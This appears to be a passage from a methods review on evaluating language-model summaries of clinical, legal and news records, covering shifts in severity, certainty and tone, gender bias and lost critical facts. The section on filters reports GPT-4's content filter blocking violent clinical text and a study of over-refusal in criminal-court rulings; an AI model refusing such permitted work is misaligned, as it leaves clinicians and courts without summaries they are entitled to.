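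Chang and colleagues conclude from the low geometric scores (last column) that ordinary measures overstate how reliable the models are. But those scores are low largely because the formula is steep. Weighting the details by consequence (middle column) raised all eight scores, so the models recovered the important details slightly better than the rest. The controllers' judgements are better evidence for the conclusion. When they rated how acceptable 200 outputs were, their ratings correlated more strongly with the geometric score (r = 0.68) than with the weighted average (0.59) or F1 (0.44).

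If the seven lines of the railway sheet had equal weights and a partial account counted as 0.5, the summary's geometric score would be 0.03 instead of 0.50. The score would also be 0.03 if the summary had kept the contributing factors and the uncertainty but lost the event and the actual harm. Only unequal weights can give those two summaries different scores, and safety analysts would have to supply the weights, as the controllers did.

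A model can recover the facts of an exchange and still misjudge its danger. In a second test, models rated the risk of 1,000 constructed readbacks, in which a pilot repeats an instruction to the controller. 300 of the readbacks were correct, so their risk could not be underrated. GPT-4o-mini underrated the risk of 459 of the 700 flawed ones (66%). Qwen-Plus underrated 49 (7%), although the two models had nearly identical geometric scores for recovering details.

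## Measuring changes in severity, certainty and tone

A summary can mention every fact on an evaluator's list and still mislead its reader. It may make a finding sound milder or worse than it is, present a suspected diagnosis as confirmed, or describe an emergency in a routine tone. Here are some invented examples.

| Change | Source record | Lowered | Raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | Moderate aortic stenosis | Mild aortic stenosis | Severe aortic stenosis |
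| Certainty | Probable pneumonia | Possible pneumonia | Pneumonia |
| Tone | Staff rang for help three times and nobody came. | Three calls for help went unanswered. | Staff rang desperately for help three times and everyone ignored them. |

An evaluator who checks only whether the summary mentions the valve disease, the pneumonia and the calls will pass all six altered versions. Severity, certainty and tone need separate scores because each can change without the others. "Possible severe pneumonia" and "severe pneumonia" differ in certainty but not in severity, and tone can change while every factual claim stays the same.

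Softening a finding can delay treatment, while exaggerating it can cause needless tests and treatment and may lead doctors to ignore warnings. An evaluator who checks only for softening would give a perfect score to a summarizer that called every stenosis severe.

Even the direction of a known error can be hard to establish. In the San Diego case of aortic stenosis, Kahl and colleagues write that the summary exaggerated the severity, whereas the physician had reported that the summary understated it. Evaluators can avoid this confusion by recording the source's grade and the summary's grade in separate columns.

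### Comparing grades in the record and the summary

Suppose an evaluator measures severity on a scale from 0 (absent) to 4 (life-threatening). The evaluator first lists the findings that appear in both the record and the summary, and counts any finding missing from the summary as an omission. Graders then score each passage alone, in shuffled order, without knowing whether it comes from the record or the summary. The shift in severity for each finding is its grade in the summary minus its grade in the record.

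Imagine that 60 matched findings produce 44 unchanged grades, 12 lowered and 4 raised. The summaries changed 16 of the 60 grades (27%), and all 16 are errors, whatever their direction. An exact sign test shows whether the errors lean one way. It ignores the unchanged findings and asks how often a split at least as uneven as 12 to 4 would occur if each change were equally likely to go up or down:

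p = 2 × [C(16,0) + C(16,1) + C(16,2) + C(16,3) + C(16,4)] / 2¹⁶ = 2 × 2,517 / 65,536 = 0.077

Here C(16,k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the 16 changes went up. Chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven, in either direction, about one time in 13, so the result is only weak evidence of softening. With twice as many findings and the same proportions, 24 lowered and 8 raised, p would be 0.007.

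The evaluator should report how many findings the summaries lowered in grade and how many they raised, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out in an average. If the summaries had lowered eight findings by one grade and raised eight by one grade, the average shift would be zero even though 16 grades were wrong.

The sign test can also mislead. A finding graded 4 can only go down, so if most findings are severe, even unbiased errors will mostly lower the grades. Showing the shifts separately for each source grade exposes this problem. Findings in the same record also aren't independent, since one bland summary may soften five of them at once. The evaluator can account for this by counting each record once, according to whether more of its findings went down or up.

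Graders also grade the same passage differently at different times, so the evaluator should have them grade some of the record's passages twice to show how many shifts occur without any summary. The sign test treats a fall from 4 to 1 the same as a fall from 3 to 2. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test accounts for the size of each shift, but the evaluator must assume that the steps on the scale are comparable.

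### Lost hedges in clinical text

Doctors use hedges such as "possible" and "cannot exclude" to show how strong the evidence is and whether the patient needs more tests. *Possible or Definite?* (Du, Lu and Qu, 2026) presents a benchmark of 1,200 extracts from discharge summaries, radiology reports and pathology reports. The benchmark contains 9,184 pairs, each linking a condition to the wording that shows how certain the writer was about it. The pairs fall into five levels of certainty: certainly absent, probable, possible, indeterminate, and mentioned only as something to check.

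GPT-OSS 120B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 summarized each extract for another clinician and rewrote it for a patient. With an ordinary prompt, the models kept the original level of certainty less than half the time and turned about two in five pairs into definite statements. Prompting them to preserve hedged statements did not fully prevent this.

The exact rates are less certain than the direction of the change. Du and colleagues extracted the pairs with fixed rules to avoid testing language models against a model's labels. Two authors with medical backgrounds checked 891 pairs and judged 82% correct. The researchers also favoured extracts with many levels of uncertainty, so a typical chart would contain fewer hedges for the models to drop.

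Evaluators who use a scale of certainty also need to record what the summary became certain about. A summary might change "pulmonary embolism cannot be excluded" to "pulmonary embolism" or to "no pulmonary embolism". Both changes remove the doubt, but the first overstates the danger and could lead to unnecessary treatment, while the second falsely reassures the reader and could lead to a missed blood clot. An evaluator who counts both as "hedge lost" would not distinguish between these errors.

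*From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured both increases and decreases in certainty. Five models rewrote 397 scientific findings and 800 sentences from radiology reports. GPT-5.4-mini then compared each original with its rewrite, without labels showing which was which, and judged which expressed more certainty. It judged every pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, and the researchers counted contradictory verdicts as ties.

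The abstract's figure of up to 75% of outputs changing in certainty comes from rewriting scientific findings as news. For radiology sentences, the rate was 24% to 38% when the models paraphrased them and 13% to 27% when they simplified them for patients. Most models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise certainty as to lower it. In one case, a report offered chronic lung disease as one possible explanation for a finding, and Qwen3 8B presented the disease as the explanation.

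Errors can also build up when software rewrites text that other software has already rewritten. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of the radiology examples after one paraphrase and 40% after five. Errors might build up similarly if a hospital summarizes notes drafted by an ambient scribe and later summarizes those summaries, although Belem and colleagues tested single sentences, not whole records.

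People often disagree about these comparisons. When 129 people judged samples from 240 pairs, their agreement was only about 0.25, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. GPT-5.4-mini's judgements correlated better with the human average than a typical individual's did (0.47 against 0.34). A verdict on one sentence is therefore weak evidence, and the method is more useful for finding a tendency across hundreds of sentences.

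### Findings that lose their limits

A summary can also overstate a finding by dropping the conditions under which it holds. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts. Peters and Chin-Yee counted a conclusion as generalized if it described a whole category of people without a number or qualifier, used the present tense, or recommended an action.

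One of the original texts reported that two weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, but had no effect on their body mass index. Llama 3.3 70B's summary described the drug as an effective and safe treatment option for such patients. It omitted the doses, the placebo, the 26 weeks and the lack of effect on body mass index.

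Peters and Chin-Yee counted both the summaries that broadened a conclusion and those that narrowed one. The newest models in their study, tested in March 2025, summarized 100 medical abstracts, 20 of which already contained a generalized conclusion. Summaries could narrow only those 20 and broaden only the other 80, so the table also gives each count as a share of the abstracts that could change that way.

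| Model, plain prompt | Became broader | Share of 80 | Became narrower | Share of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 71 | 89% | 2 | 10% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 48 | 60% | 3 | 15% |
| DeepSeek | 29 | 36% | 3 | 15% |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 26 | 33% | 5 | 25% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 22 | 28% | 2 | 10% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14 | 18% | 3 | 15% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet broadened the claims of 14 abstracts and narrowed those of 3. Errors with no preferred direction could have produced this split, even though a sign test gives p = 0.013, because the model broadened restricted abstracts and narrowed general ones at nearly the same rate. For Llama 3.3 and ChatGPT-4o, the two rates are much too far apart for such errors to explain. Readers of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's summaries would still have seen a greater number of generalized conclusions than readers of the abstracts.

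Some of these changes matter more than others. Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings* gives the example of "The treatment was effective in this study" becoming "The treatment is effective". Many readers would take the first as a result and the second as advice. But a change of tense is sometimes harmless, and Peters and Chin-Yee did not judge whether the evidence justified the broader claim. Readers may also disagree about what a claim covers. *Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2025) found mismatches in how laypeople, scientists and language models interpret unquantified statements such as "statins reduce cardiovascular events". An evaluator who uses a language model to grade the scope of claims should therefore check its grades against those of the intended readers.

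In summaries of 100 full medical articles, the odds of a generalized conclusion were nearly five times as high for the models as for the specialists who write for *NEJM Journal Watch*.

Instructing models not to introduce inaccuracies nearly doubled the odds of a generalized conclusion, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved, broadening 8 abstracts instead of 14. Temperature controls how random a model's word choices are, and lowering it from 0.7 to 0 cut the odds of a generalized conclusion by 76%. In tests by Belem and colleagues, however, always choosing the most likely word, as a model does at temperature 0, increased distortion of certainty. The studies used different models and measured different things, so evaluators should test a setting on their own records and for the kind of change that matters to them.

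### Care records with the gender swapped

A summarizer may also soften some patients' records more than others. *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (Rickman, 2025) tested for this using 200- to 500-word descriptions of older people's care needs, written by social workers at a London local authority between 2010 and 2020. Llama 3 corrected the spelling and punctuation, then produced a version of each description with the person's gender swapped. Rickman discarded pairs whose sentences didn't match in length and texts that wouldn't make sense after a swap, such as those mentioning a mastectomy.

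That left 617 pairs, 361 originally about women and 256 about men. Four models summarized both versions of each text at six length settings, producing 29,616 summaries. Two were small open models from 2024, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 7B, and two were models from 2019, BART and T5, included for comparison. Since the two versions differed only in gender, any consistent difference between their summaries had to come from the summarizer.

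Llama 3 showed no significant gender difference in sentiment, themes or individual words. Gemma showed all three.

| Count in Gemma's summaries | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Terms for physical health | 14,391 | 15,065 |
| Terms for mental health | 3,351 | 3,623 |
| "Unable" | 276 | 373 |
| "Complex" | 105 | 167 |
| "Disabled" | 1 | 18 |
| "Text" | 5,042 | 2,726 |

The last row reflects how Gemma often opened women's summaries with phrases such as "The text describes", but started men's summaries with their needs. Gemma also described women's needs more euphemistically. It described an 84-year-old man as having a complex medical history, "no care package and poor mobility". Given the same record with a woman's name, it wrote "Despite her limitations, she is independent and able to maintain her personal care". In another pair, the man's summary listed delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19,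 while the woman's referred to "subsequent health complications". Care managers use such records to decide how much help someone gets and how soon, so the woman might wait longer for help with the same needs.

The overall differences were smaller than these examples suggest. Gemma used about 5% more physical health terms and 8% more mental health terms for men than for women. Two automated sentiment tools rated its summaries about women as more positive, but by less than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. The tools' scores for the same summaries barely correlated (r = 0.09), so a finding from either one alone would be weak. The word counts and paired examples are better evidence because readers can see what changed.

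A swap experiment compares two summaries, so it can't show which one departs from the record. Gemma might have softened the women's needs, exaggerated the men's, or done both. Rickman partly addressed this by checking whether any of 54 medical terms appeared in a summary but not in its source. There were only 18 cases across all four models, so invented diagnoses don't explain the gap, and Gemma must have dropped or blurred diagnoses more often for women. An evaluator would still have to grade each summary against its record, as in the worked example above, to determine whether "complex" was a fair description of the men.

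Llama 3's result needs some caution because the model had also cleaned and rewritten the inputs, which may have made them easier for it to summarize consistently. Rickman found the same contrast between the two models in about 400 synthetic case notes. Both models are old and small, so the results may not hold for their successors. A care provider could easily use the same method on its own records, swapping age or ethnicity instead of gender.

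### Muted and heightened tone

The largest study of tone is about news. In *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*, Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026) collected summaries of 13,777 American political articles in February and March 2026. They used the built-in summary buttons in Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Perplexity Comet, then labeled each article and summary with automated classifiers.

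| Tone | Articles with it that lost some or all of it | Articles without it that gained it |
|---|---|---|
| Negativity | 34.8% | 8.8% |
| Anger | 56.1% | 2.3% |
| Fear | 21.2% | 11.7% |

The two columns have different denominators. This hardly matters for negativity, because about half of the articles were negative. But 10,693 articles expressed fear and only 3,084 did not. The average browser therefore reduced fear in about 2,270 articles and introduced it in about 360, a sixfold difference, even though the rates differ by a factor of less than two. The rates show how likely an article of a given kind is to change, but measuring the effect on the whole collection requires the counts. The classifiers also add some error, since their fear labels matched human labels only 74% of the time in a small check.

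Xia and colleagues read the articles whose summaries were more negative or fearful than the original in all three browsers, and found little invented material. The summaries had mostly condensed the criticism and threats into short, direct claims, weakened the hedges and dropped the mitigating context. In one case, the tone changed because the summaries reordered events. The article began with a fire that was under control, but the summaries began with the fire breaking out. A fact-by-fact check would have missed this change because the summaries kept every fact.

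Older models didn't consistently reduce negative tone either. In *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025) had four models, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 8B, summarize 1,000 news interviews. Between 8.9% and 13.1% of all summaries turned a negative interview neutral, and 7.3% to 8.6% turned a neutral one negative. In summaries of 1,000 product reviews, the most common change was from positive to neutral.

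Xia and colleagues mostly treat calmer news as an improvement, although they acknowledge that tone can convey urgency. In a clinical or incident record, an evaluator has to judge which expressions of emotion inform the reader. A summary can usually omit a nurse's irritation with a colleague, but a mother's repeated plea that her baby "isn't right" may be the only early sign of a serious illness. A general sentiment classifier would score the loss of either as a reduction in negativity.

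### Whether preference training makes summaries neutral

One proposed cause of muted tone is preference training, in which developers adjust a model to produce answers that people prefer. Krasitskii, Gelbukh and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Summaries Turn Neutral* that this training teaches models to choose safe, neutral words. They trained two small models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, to summarize Reddit posts and news articles with clear sentiment, and measured how much the summaries' sentiment scores varied. A low variance means that the summaries are similar in tone, but that tone may not be neutral.

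In the main method, PPO, training aims to maximize

E[ R(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) ]

Here x is the source text, y is a summary of it, and R is a score that predicts how much people would like the summary. The model being trained gives y the probability π(y|x), and the starting model gives it π₀(y|x). The second term penalizes the model for drifting from the starting model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The other method, DPO, learns directly from pairs of better and worse summaries and also uses β to keep the model close to the starting model.

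| Model | β | Sentiment variance | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 0.210 | – |
| PPO | 0.05 | 0.184 | −12% |
| PPO | 0.10 | 0.121 | −42% |
| PPO | 0.20 | 0.073 | −65% |
| DPO | 0.1 | 0.168 | −20% |
| DPO | 0.2 | 0.152 | −28% |
| DPO | 0.5 | 0.141 | −33% |

Krasitskii and colleagues put the loss under PPO at 30% to 40%, which roughly fits only the middle setting. They attribute the loss to the pull towards the starting model, because variance fell as β rose. But the starting model had the most varied sentiment of all. The summary probabilities that maximize the formula are proportional to π₀(y|x) × exp(R(x, y)/β). As β grows, the exponential approaches 1, so the probabilities approach those of the starting model. A very strong pull should therefore bring the variance back to the starting model's 0.210, yet the strongest pull they tested under PPO reduced it to 0.073.

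The paper doesn't explain this discrepancy. Training may not have reached the best solution at each setting, something else may have differed between the runs, or the values of β may be mislabelled. The preference score R doesn't explain it, because R should have the most influence when the pull is weakest, and the runs with the weakest pull lost the least variance. Runs with β at zero and at a very high value would help to show what went wrong.

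A second piece of evidence for the pull is also doubtful. Krasitskii and colleagues attribute to the pull about 82% of the suppression of emotional words. But in their table, the positive and negative shares for each part of the training objective add up to 1 (0.18 and 0.82 for the pull, 0.42 and 0.58 for the preference score). The 82% therefore seems to be the negative share of the pull's influence, not the pull's share of all the suppression. They restored some of the lost variance by relaxing the pull for emotional words, but that result repeats the pattern in the table without explaining it.

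The finding that preference training made these models' summaries more neutral is better supported than the explanation for it. The effect appeared under both methods, and three people who compared 50 pairs of summaries also found the trained model's versions more neutral. Whether the same happens with large current models or clinical records is unknown. A general tendency towards neutral wording would not explain why Gemma softened its descriptions of women's needs more than men's, or why some summaries turned neutral interviews negative.

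Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that preference training makes summaries more confident and general, because raters may favour confident, widely applicable answers over careful ones. Raters could also prefer calm prose, in which case training would both mute emotion and remove hedges. Peters and Chin-Yee compared finished models, so they couldn't test the effect of preference training. A direct test would have one model summarize the same charts before and after preference training, with separate grades for severity, certainty and tone.

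## Testing whether losses concentrate on rare or alarming details

A summarizer that mostly drops allergies and suicidal thoughts is more dangerous than one that drops the same number of facts at random. Models might drop such details more often because they learn from ordinary text, which may lead them to favour ordinary content, and because developers train them to be careful with violent and sexual material. But alarming facts also stand out, and a model that has learned what readers care about should tend to keep them.

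The suspicion is that models lose facts more often when the facts are clinically critical, rare or disturbing. These are three separate claims, because a fact can have one of these properties without the others. Crushing chest pain is critical but common in emergency departments. An extra rib is rare and usually harmless. A knife attack 30 years ago is disturbing but may be irrelevant to today's treatment. A fact can also be rare in two senses, either because few records contain it or because a record mentions it only once. Dou and colleagues found that settlement terms, which models often lost, were rare in both senses.

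### Position, repetition and compression

Suppose an evaluator finds that summaries lose 15% of critical facts and 10% of the rest. Severity may play no part in this difference if the critical facts also tend to appear in parts of the record that models omit more often, be mentioned fewer times or come from longer records.

*Inhibitory Attention for Clinical Long-Context Reasoning* (2026) measured how a fact's position in a patient record affected how well six model variants retrieved it. Accuracy was 59.5% when the answer lay 20% to 30% of the way through the record and 37.6% at 70% to 80%. These were the best and worst of ten bands, so comparing them exaggerates the effect. Average accuracy across the middle of the record was only two points lower than elsewhere. Position mattered most for laboratory results and medications, which are often critical.

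Retrieving a fact on request is easier than choosing it for a summary, but summaries show a similar pattern. In *Unstructured Evidence Attribution for Long Context Query Focused Summarization* (2025), all the base models took less evidence from the middle of long documents than from the rest. Extra training could reduce this bias, but only with shuffled documents. The human-written summaries drew evenly on the whole document in all but one of the collections.

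Repetition gives a model more chances to pick up a fact. When Fox and colleagues mapped the facts in their corrected clinical notes, 51.6% of the critical details appeared more than once, compared with 61.2% of the supporting ones. If no fact appeared more than twice, a summarizer that lost 30% of facts mentioned once and 9% of facts mentioned twice would lose about 19% of the critical details and 17% of the supporting ones, even though severity had no effect on what it dropped. The difference is small here, but it could be mistaken for a tendency to drop critical facts.

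Compression can have a larger effect. A 200-word summary is 40% as long as a 500-word record but only 10% as long as a 2,000-word one. Serious cases often generate longer records, so an evaluator who compares them with minor cases may be measuring the effect of how much the model had to cut, not of how serious the case was.

These features don't fully determine what belongs in a summary. Lin and colleagues trained a model to predict which sentences clinicians would include in a hospital course. The model used each sentence's position, length and repetition as well as its wording and context, and it outperformed rankings by position, length or repetition alone. An evaluator has to hold the other features constant to see the effect of content.

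### Shoplifting and terrorism cases

The clearest reported difference between serious and minor cases comes from criminal justice. In *Evaluating LLM summarisation in high-risk, public-sector contexts* (2025), Rickman tested six small models on texts such as sentencing remarks and offending histories. The summaries kept 92.7% of the key facts in shoplifting cases and 84.3% in terrorism cases.

Rickman reports the gap as an odds ratio. The odds of keeping a fact are the probability of keeping it divided by the probability of losing it, so the raw figures give

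odds ratio = (0.843 / 0.157) / (0.927 / 0.073) = 5.37 / 12.70 = 0.42

Rickman's regression, which allows for differences between models and between individual cases, puts the odds ratio at 0.398. Terrorism summaries kept 84.3% of the facts, compared with 92.7% for the other summaries, so they were 91% as likely to include any given fact. The results page gives this likelihood as about 40% because it treats the odds ratio as a ratio of probabilities. That would mean terrorism summaries kept only 37% of the facts. When an outcome is common, as keeping a fact was here, an odds ratio is much further from 1 than the ratio of probabilities. The omission rate, which roughly doubled from 7.3% to 15.7%, gives a better idea of the gap.

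The models differed widely. The last column of the table uses a second scoring method, which counts a fact as kept only if the similarity score between the expected and matched text exceeds 0.85.

| Model | Omitted, shoplifting | Omitted, terrorism | Odds ratio | Omitted, terrorism, similarity scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 Mini | 0.1% | 7.6% | 0.013 | 18.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 7.4% | 28.2% | 0.203 | 39.4% |
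| GPT-4.1 mini | 5.9% | 14.0% | 0.382 | 26.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 3.1% | 7.6% | 0.390 | 20.5% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 22.9% | 30.6% | 0.669 | 32.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 4.6% | 6.3% | 0.726 | 19.3% |

GPT-4o mini had the largest increase in the share of facts lost between shoplifting and terrorism cases, at nearly 21 percentage points. Grok 3 Mini had by far the most extreme odds ratio because it lost almost nothing in the shoplifting cases. It lost the same share of terrorism facts as Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

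Similarity scoring raised the average omission rate for terrorism to 26.2% but left the rate for shoplifting at about 7%. The two sets of facts must therefore differ in a way that affects the scoring. Perhaps the terrorism facts are longer or easier to paraphrase. The same difference could explain part of the original gap.

The cases may also differ in much more than the crime. A terrorism case may have a longer record, more charges and more complicated evidence. Rickman's regression gives each case its own level of difficulty, but every case belongs to only one of the two sets, so the regression can't separate the effect of the subject from the effects of these other differences. The published results don't include the number of cases or the length of the records. They also don't separate alarming facts from routine ones within a terrorism case, so the extra losses could have fallen mostly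 on routine details. Rickman describes the results as provisional and plans to add more models and types of case.

### Filters that block disturbing records

Disturbing content can stop a model from producing a summary at all. In *Real-World Implementation of Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Discharge Summaries*, GPT-4's default content filter blocked prompts containing language it classed as violent, and the researchers had to set up a different filter. A hospital will notice when no summary appears, but it is much less likely to notice when a summary leaves out only an assault.

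*Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (2026) provides material for testing both refusals and silent omissions. The researchers picked 648 extracts containing obscene, sexual or violent terms from more than 15,000 Swiss criminal rulings, then kept the 100 most severe. Of these, 89% concern sexual content or minors and 11% physical violence. The researchers selected the extracts by content, regardless of whether models refused them, so the selection doesn't inflate the refusal rate. To test for silent omissions, an evaluator would also need ordinary extracts of similar length and a list of the facts in each extract.

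### Why a count of severe omissions is not enough

The scribe census by Fox and colleagues seems to show that errors fall on critical facts. Allergy and medication failures were the largest group, at 111 of the 618 errors. In one consultation, the patient answered the clinician's question about allergies, but the note recorded a prescription and left out the allergy status. Another ten errors turned urgent warnings into routine follow-up. One clinician told a patient to make urgent contact if they had sudden weight gain, but the note said to book a routine appointment for it. Models using the severity rubric graded 476 of 617 errors (77%) as critical.

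The 77% can't show that the scribes lose critical facts more often than minor ones, because the census had already filtered out most of the minor errors before the grading began. The 111 allergy and medication failures represent only about 47 distinct errors, because several searches could find the same one.

Some of them aren't losses either, since at least 20 came from the search for fabricated content. In one chest-pain consultation, the patient's answer about allergies was inaudible, but the note recorded a definite aspirin allergy. A doctor relying on that note might withhold aspirin from someone having a heart attack, which is the reverse of the danger in summary A.

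A more basic problem is that nearly every consultation involves medication, so a scribe has many chances to get it wrong. An evaluator needs to know how many critical facts the scribe could have lost. For example, an audit might cover records containing 900 facts and find that the summaries omit 30 critical facts and 60 others.

| Critical facts in the records | Other facts in the records | Critical facts omitted | Other facts omitted |
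|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 600 | 30 (10%) | 60 (10%) |
| 150 | 750 | 30 (20%) | 60 (8%) |
| 600 | 300 | 30 (5%) | 60 (20%) |

We can't tell from the counts of omissions whether the model drops critical facts more often than other facts, less often, or at the same rate, because the same 90 omissions could occur in all three cases.

Williams and colleagues give some worrying examples, but these have the same limitation. Besides the stroke alert and the eye pressure measurement, GPT-4 left a concern about a paracetamol overdose out of a summary. The audit doesn't show how many other stroke alerts and overdoses the summaries kept. The most common type of omission was abnormal examination findings, such as a cut or a heart murmur, with 13 cases.

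The census could be extended to test whether the scribes omit critical facts more often than minor ones. Fox and colleagues already have fact sheets for most of its consultations, so graders could apply the severity rubric to every fact on those sheets. Evaluators could then compare the percentage of critical facts missing from the scribes' notes with the percentage of minor facts missing.

### Tests on suicide, violence and abuse

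In *A Human-Governed Clinical Informatics Framework for Safe AI-Assisted Mental Health Counseling*, Yang and Ha (2026) looked directly for lost references to suicide in 139 summaries that KoAlpaca, an older model with 12.8 billion parameters, wrote of Korean counselling sessions. They used automated rules to find high-risk keywords that appeared in the session transcript or the human-written summary but had no counterpart in the model's summary.

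| Missing keywords | Summaries flagged |
|---|---|
| Self-harm or suicide | 8 (5.8%) |
| Addiction risk | 19 (13.7%) |
| Trauma or violence | 21 (15.1%) |

The percentages use all 139 summaries as the denominator, and Yang and Ha don't report how many sessions mentioned suicide. If 16 sessions did, the model left suicide out of half of their summaries, but if 80 did, it left it out of only a tenth. The three rates also don't show which subject the model was most likely to omit when it came up, because trauma may have come up more often than suicide.

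The flags are also imprecise, because a keyword rule can flag a summary that conveys the danger in other words, and no clinician checked the results. About a quarter of the summaries were less than half as long as the human-written ones, so compression may explain some of the losses. Another count from the same study is evidence against the idea that the model avoided alarming content. Only 4 summaries lacked an expected section on risk factors, while 12 lacked the section on improvement and 19 lacked the section on the counsellor's interventions. However, a summary can include a risk section but omit its most important sentence.

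No published study appears to compare how often summaries lose safeguarding concerns or red-flag symptoms with how often they lose ordinary facts from the same records. Social workers have described AI software adding alarming content. Global Government Forum's *Scribe and prejudice?* (2026) lists false reports of suicidal ideation among the errors social workers caught in AI-generated documents. Social Work Today reported one such case, in which the client had never talked about suicide. An evaluator who tests only for dropped warnings would miss these errors, which could lead to an unnecessary and distressing intervention.

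### Rare topics that models kept

Rarity alone doesn't seem to make models drop a topic. In *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models*, Trienes and colleagues (2025) had 13 models from 2023 and 2024 summarize the same texts in 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 words. A model with less space should drop the least important content first, so comparing the summaries at different lengths should show what it prioritizes.

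For one set of texts, 200 abstracts of clinical trials, Trienes and colleagues compiled 21 questions that a summary might answer, such as which condition the trial treated. They split each abstract's answers into separate claims and measured what share of the claims appeared in summaries of each length. Only 40% of the abstracts covered biological markers and 26% covered adverse effects, but the summaries consistently represented these topics when the abstract covered them. Trienes and colleagues conclude that a topic's frequency does not by itself predict whether models keep it.

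This is good evidence against a simple preference for common topics, but it covers only mildly rare ones. A topic that appears in a quarter of all abstracts is far more common than many of the warnings that worry clinicians. Adverse effects are also a standard part of trial reports, so a model will have seen many examples of them in training. The abstracts averaged 290 words, so the longest summaries had to leave out little. The question about adverse effects also doesn't distinguish serious effects, such as death, from minor ones, such as headache.

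The results are less reassuring about facts that experts consider critical. All three physicians in the study gave a trial's statistical results the top importance rating of 5. The models' summaries implied a rating of about 2.5 and mostly left these results out at lengths below 100 words. Across all four sets of texts, the correlation between what a model kept and what experts considered important was 0.25 for GPT-4o and 0.35 for Llama 3.1 70B, compared with 0.22 for randomly selected text. No model could have matched every expert, because the physicians' own ratings had an average correlation of only 0.46. A model can therefore lose important facts because it ranks importance differently from the reader, without any special tendency to avoid rare or alarming ones.

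A model's answers about which topics matter most don't reliably predict what it keeps in a summary. GPT-4o's ratings of the topics had a correlation of only 0.50 with what it kept.

### Psychiatric symptoms in scribed notes

*Psychiatric Documentation and Management in Primary Care With Artificial Intelligence Scribe Use* (2026) found higher levels of psychiatric symptoms in AI-scribed notes than in other notes, across all six groups of symptoms studied. If AI scribes suppressed distressing content, the levels might have been lower. The study covered 20,302 notes from annual primary care visits at two Massachusetts hospital systems between February 2023 and February 2025. The researchers matched visits that used an AI scribe with similar visits that used a human scribe, visits without a scribe in the same period, and visits from before AI scribes were introduced. GPT-4o estimated the level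 of symptoms in each note.

This result is hard to reconcile with a general suppression of psychiatric content. But the study compared notes with other notes, and testing for omissions would require comparing them with what the patients said. A scribe could record every remark about poor sleep and still leave out one about suicide. GPT-4o may also have given higher scores to longer or more detailed notes.

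Despite the additional documentation, doctors using an AI scribe were less likely to make a referral, record a new psychiatric diagnosis or prescribe an antidepressant than doctors working without one in the same period (adjusted odds ratio 0.83, 95% confidence interval 0.72 to 0.95). If doctors without a scribe had taken one of these steps in 10% of visits, for example, that ratio would correspond to 8.4% of visits with an AI scribe. For human scribes, the ratio was 0.97, which is consistent with no difference. Important symptoms may be easier to overlook in a fuller note, or the doctors who used AI scribes may have differed from the others in ways that the matching did not account for.

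### An experiment that could separate the causes

In an earlier test of gender bias, Rickman swapped the gender in each care record and kept the rest the same. Evaluators could similarly insert one fact into a record and change one property of that fact at a time. The following examples would suit an emergency department record.

| Property | One version | Other version |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | Aspirin causes mild indigestion | Aspirin causes throat swelling |
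| Rarity | Penicillin causes throat swelling | Chlorhexidine, an antiseptic, causes throat swelling |
| Disturbing content | A falling shelf knocked the patient out | A stranger with a hammer knocked the patient out |
| Number of mentions | One | Three |
| Position | Near the start | Three-quarters of the way through |

Clinicians should confirm beforehand that the two versions differ only in the intended property. The disturbing version is the hardest to write correctly, because violence often matters to a patient's care. If a relative had swung the hammer, for instance, the hospital would need to consider whether the patient was safe at home.

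The evaluator should also test the properties in combination, since a model might keep a severe fact that appears near the start of a record but drop the same fact when it appears near the end. Two versions of each of the five properties give 32 combinations, and each record can be tested with a few chosen at random. Adding ordinary notes to a record while keeping the summary length fixed would show the effect of compression. Each record also needs a version without the inserted fact, to show how often the model invents that fact.

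Scorers should not know which version they are reading. They should record softened facts separately from missing ones. Otherwise, a euphemism like those in Gemma's summaries of women's records could be counted as a preserved fact. They should also count refusals separately, because a blocked prompt is a different failure from an incomplete summary.

The number of facts needed depends on the size of the difference. To compare omission rates p₁ and p₂ in two independent groups, the evaluator needs about

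n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

facts per group. The 1.96 limits the risk of finding a difference that doesn't exist to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting one that does. For omission rates of 7% and 14%, close to Rickman's averages, n is 297. Distinguishing 7% from 10% would take about 1,350 facts per group.

Facts from the same record provide less information than facts from different records, because one poor summary can lose several at once. If each record contributes m facts and their outcomes have a correlation of ρ, the evaluator should multiply the sample size n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With ten facts per record and a correlation of 0.1, the required sample rises from 297 facts to 564. Having six models summarize the same record, or one model summarize it five times, doesn't add independent facts.

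Testing both versions in the same record can reduce the number of records needed, because each record serves as its own comparison. Suppose that 5% of records lose the fact in both versions, 9% lose only the severe version and 2% lose only the mild one. The overall loss rates are still 14% for the severe version and 7% for the mild one, but about 175 records would be enough.

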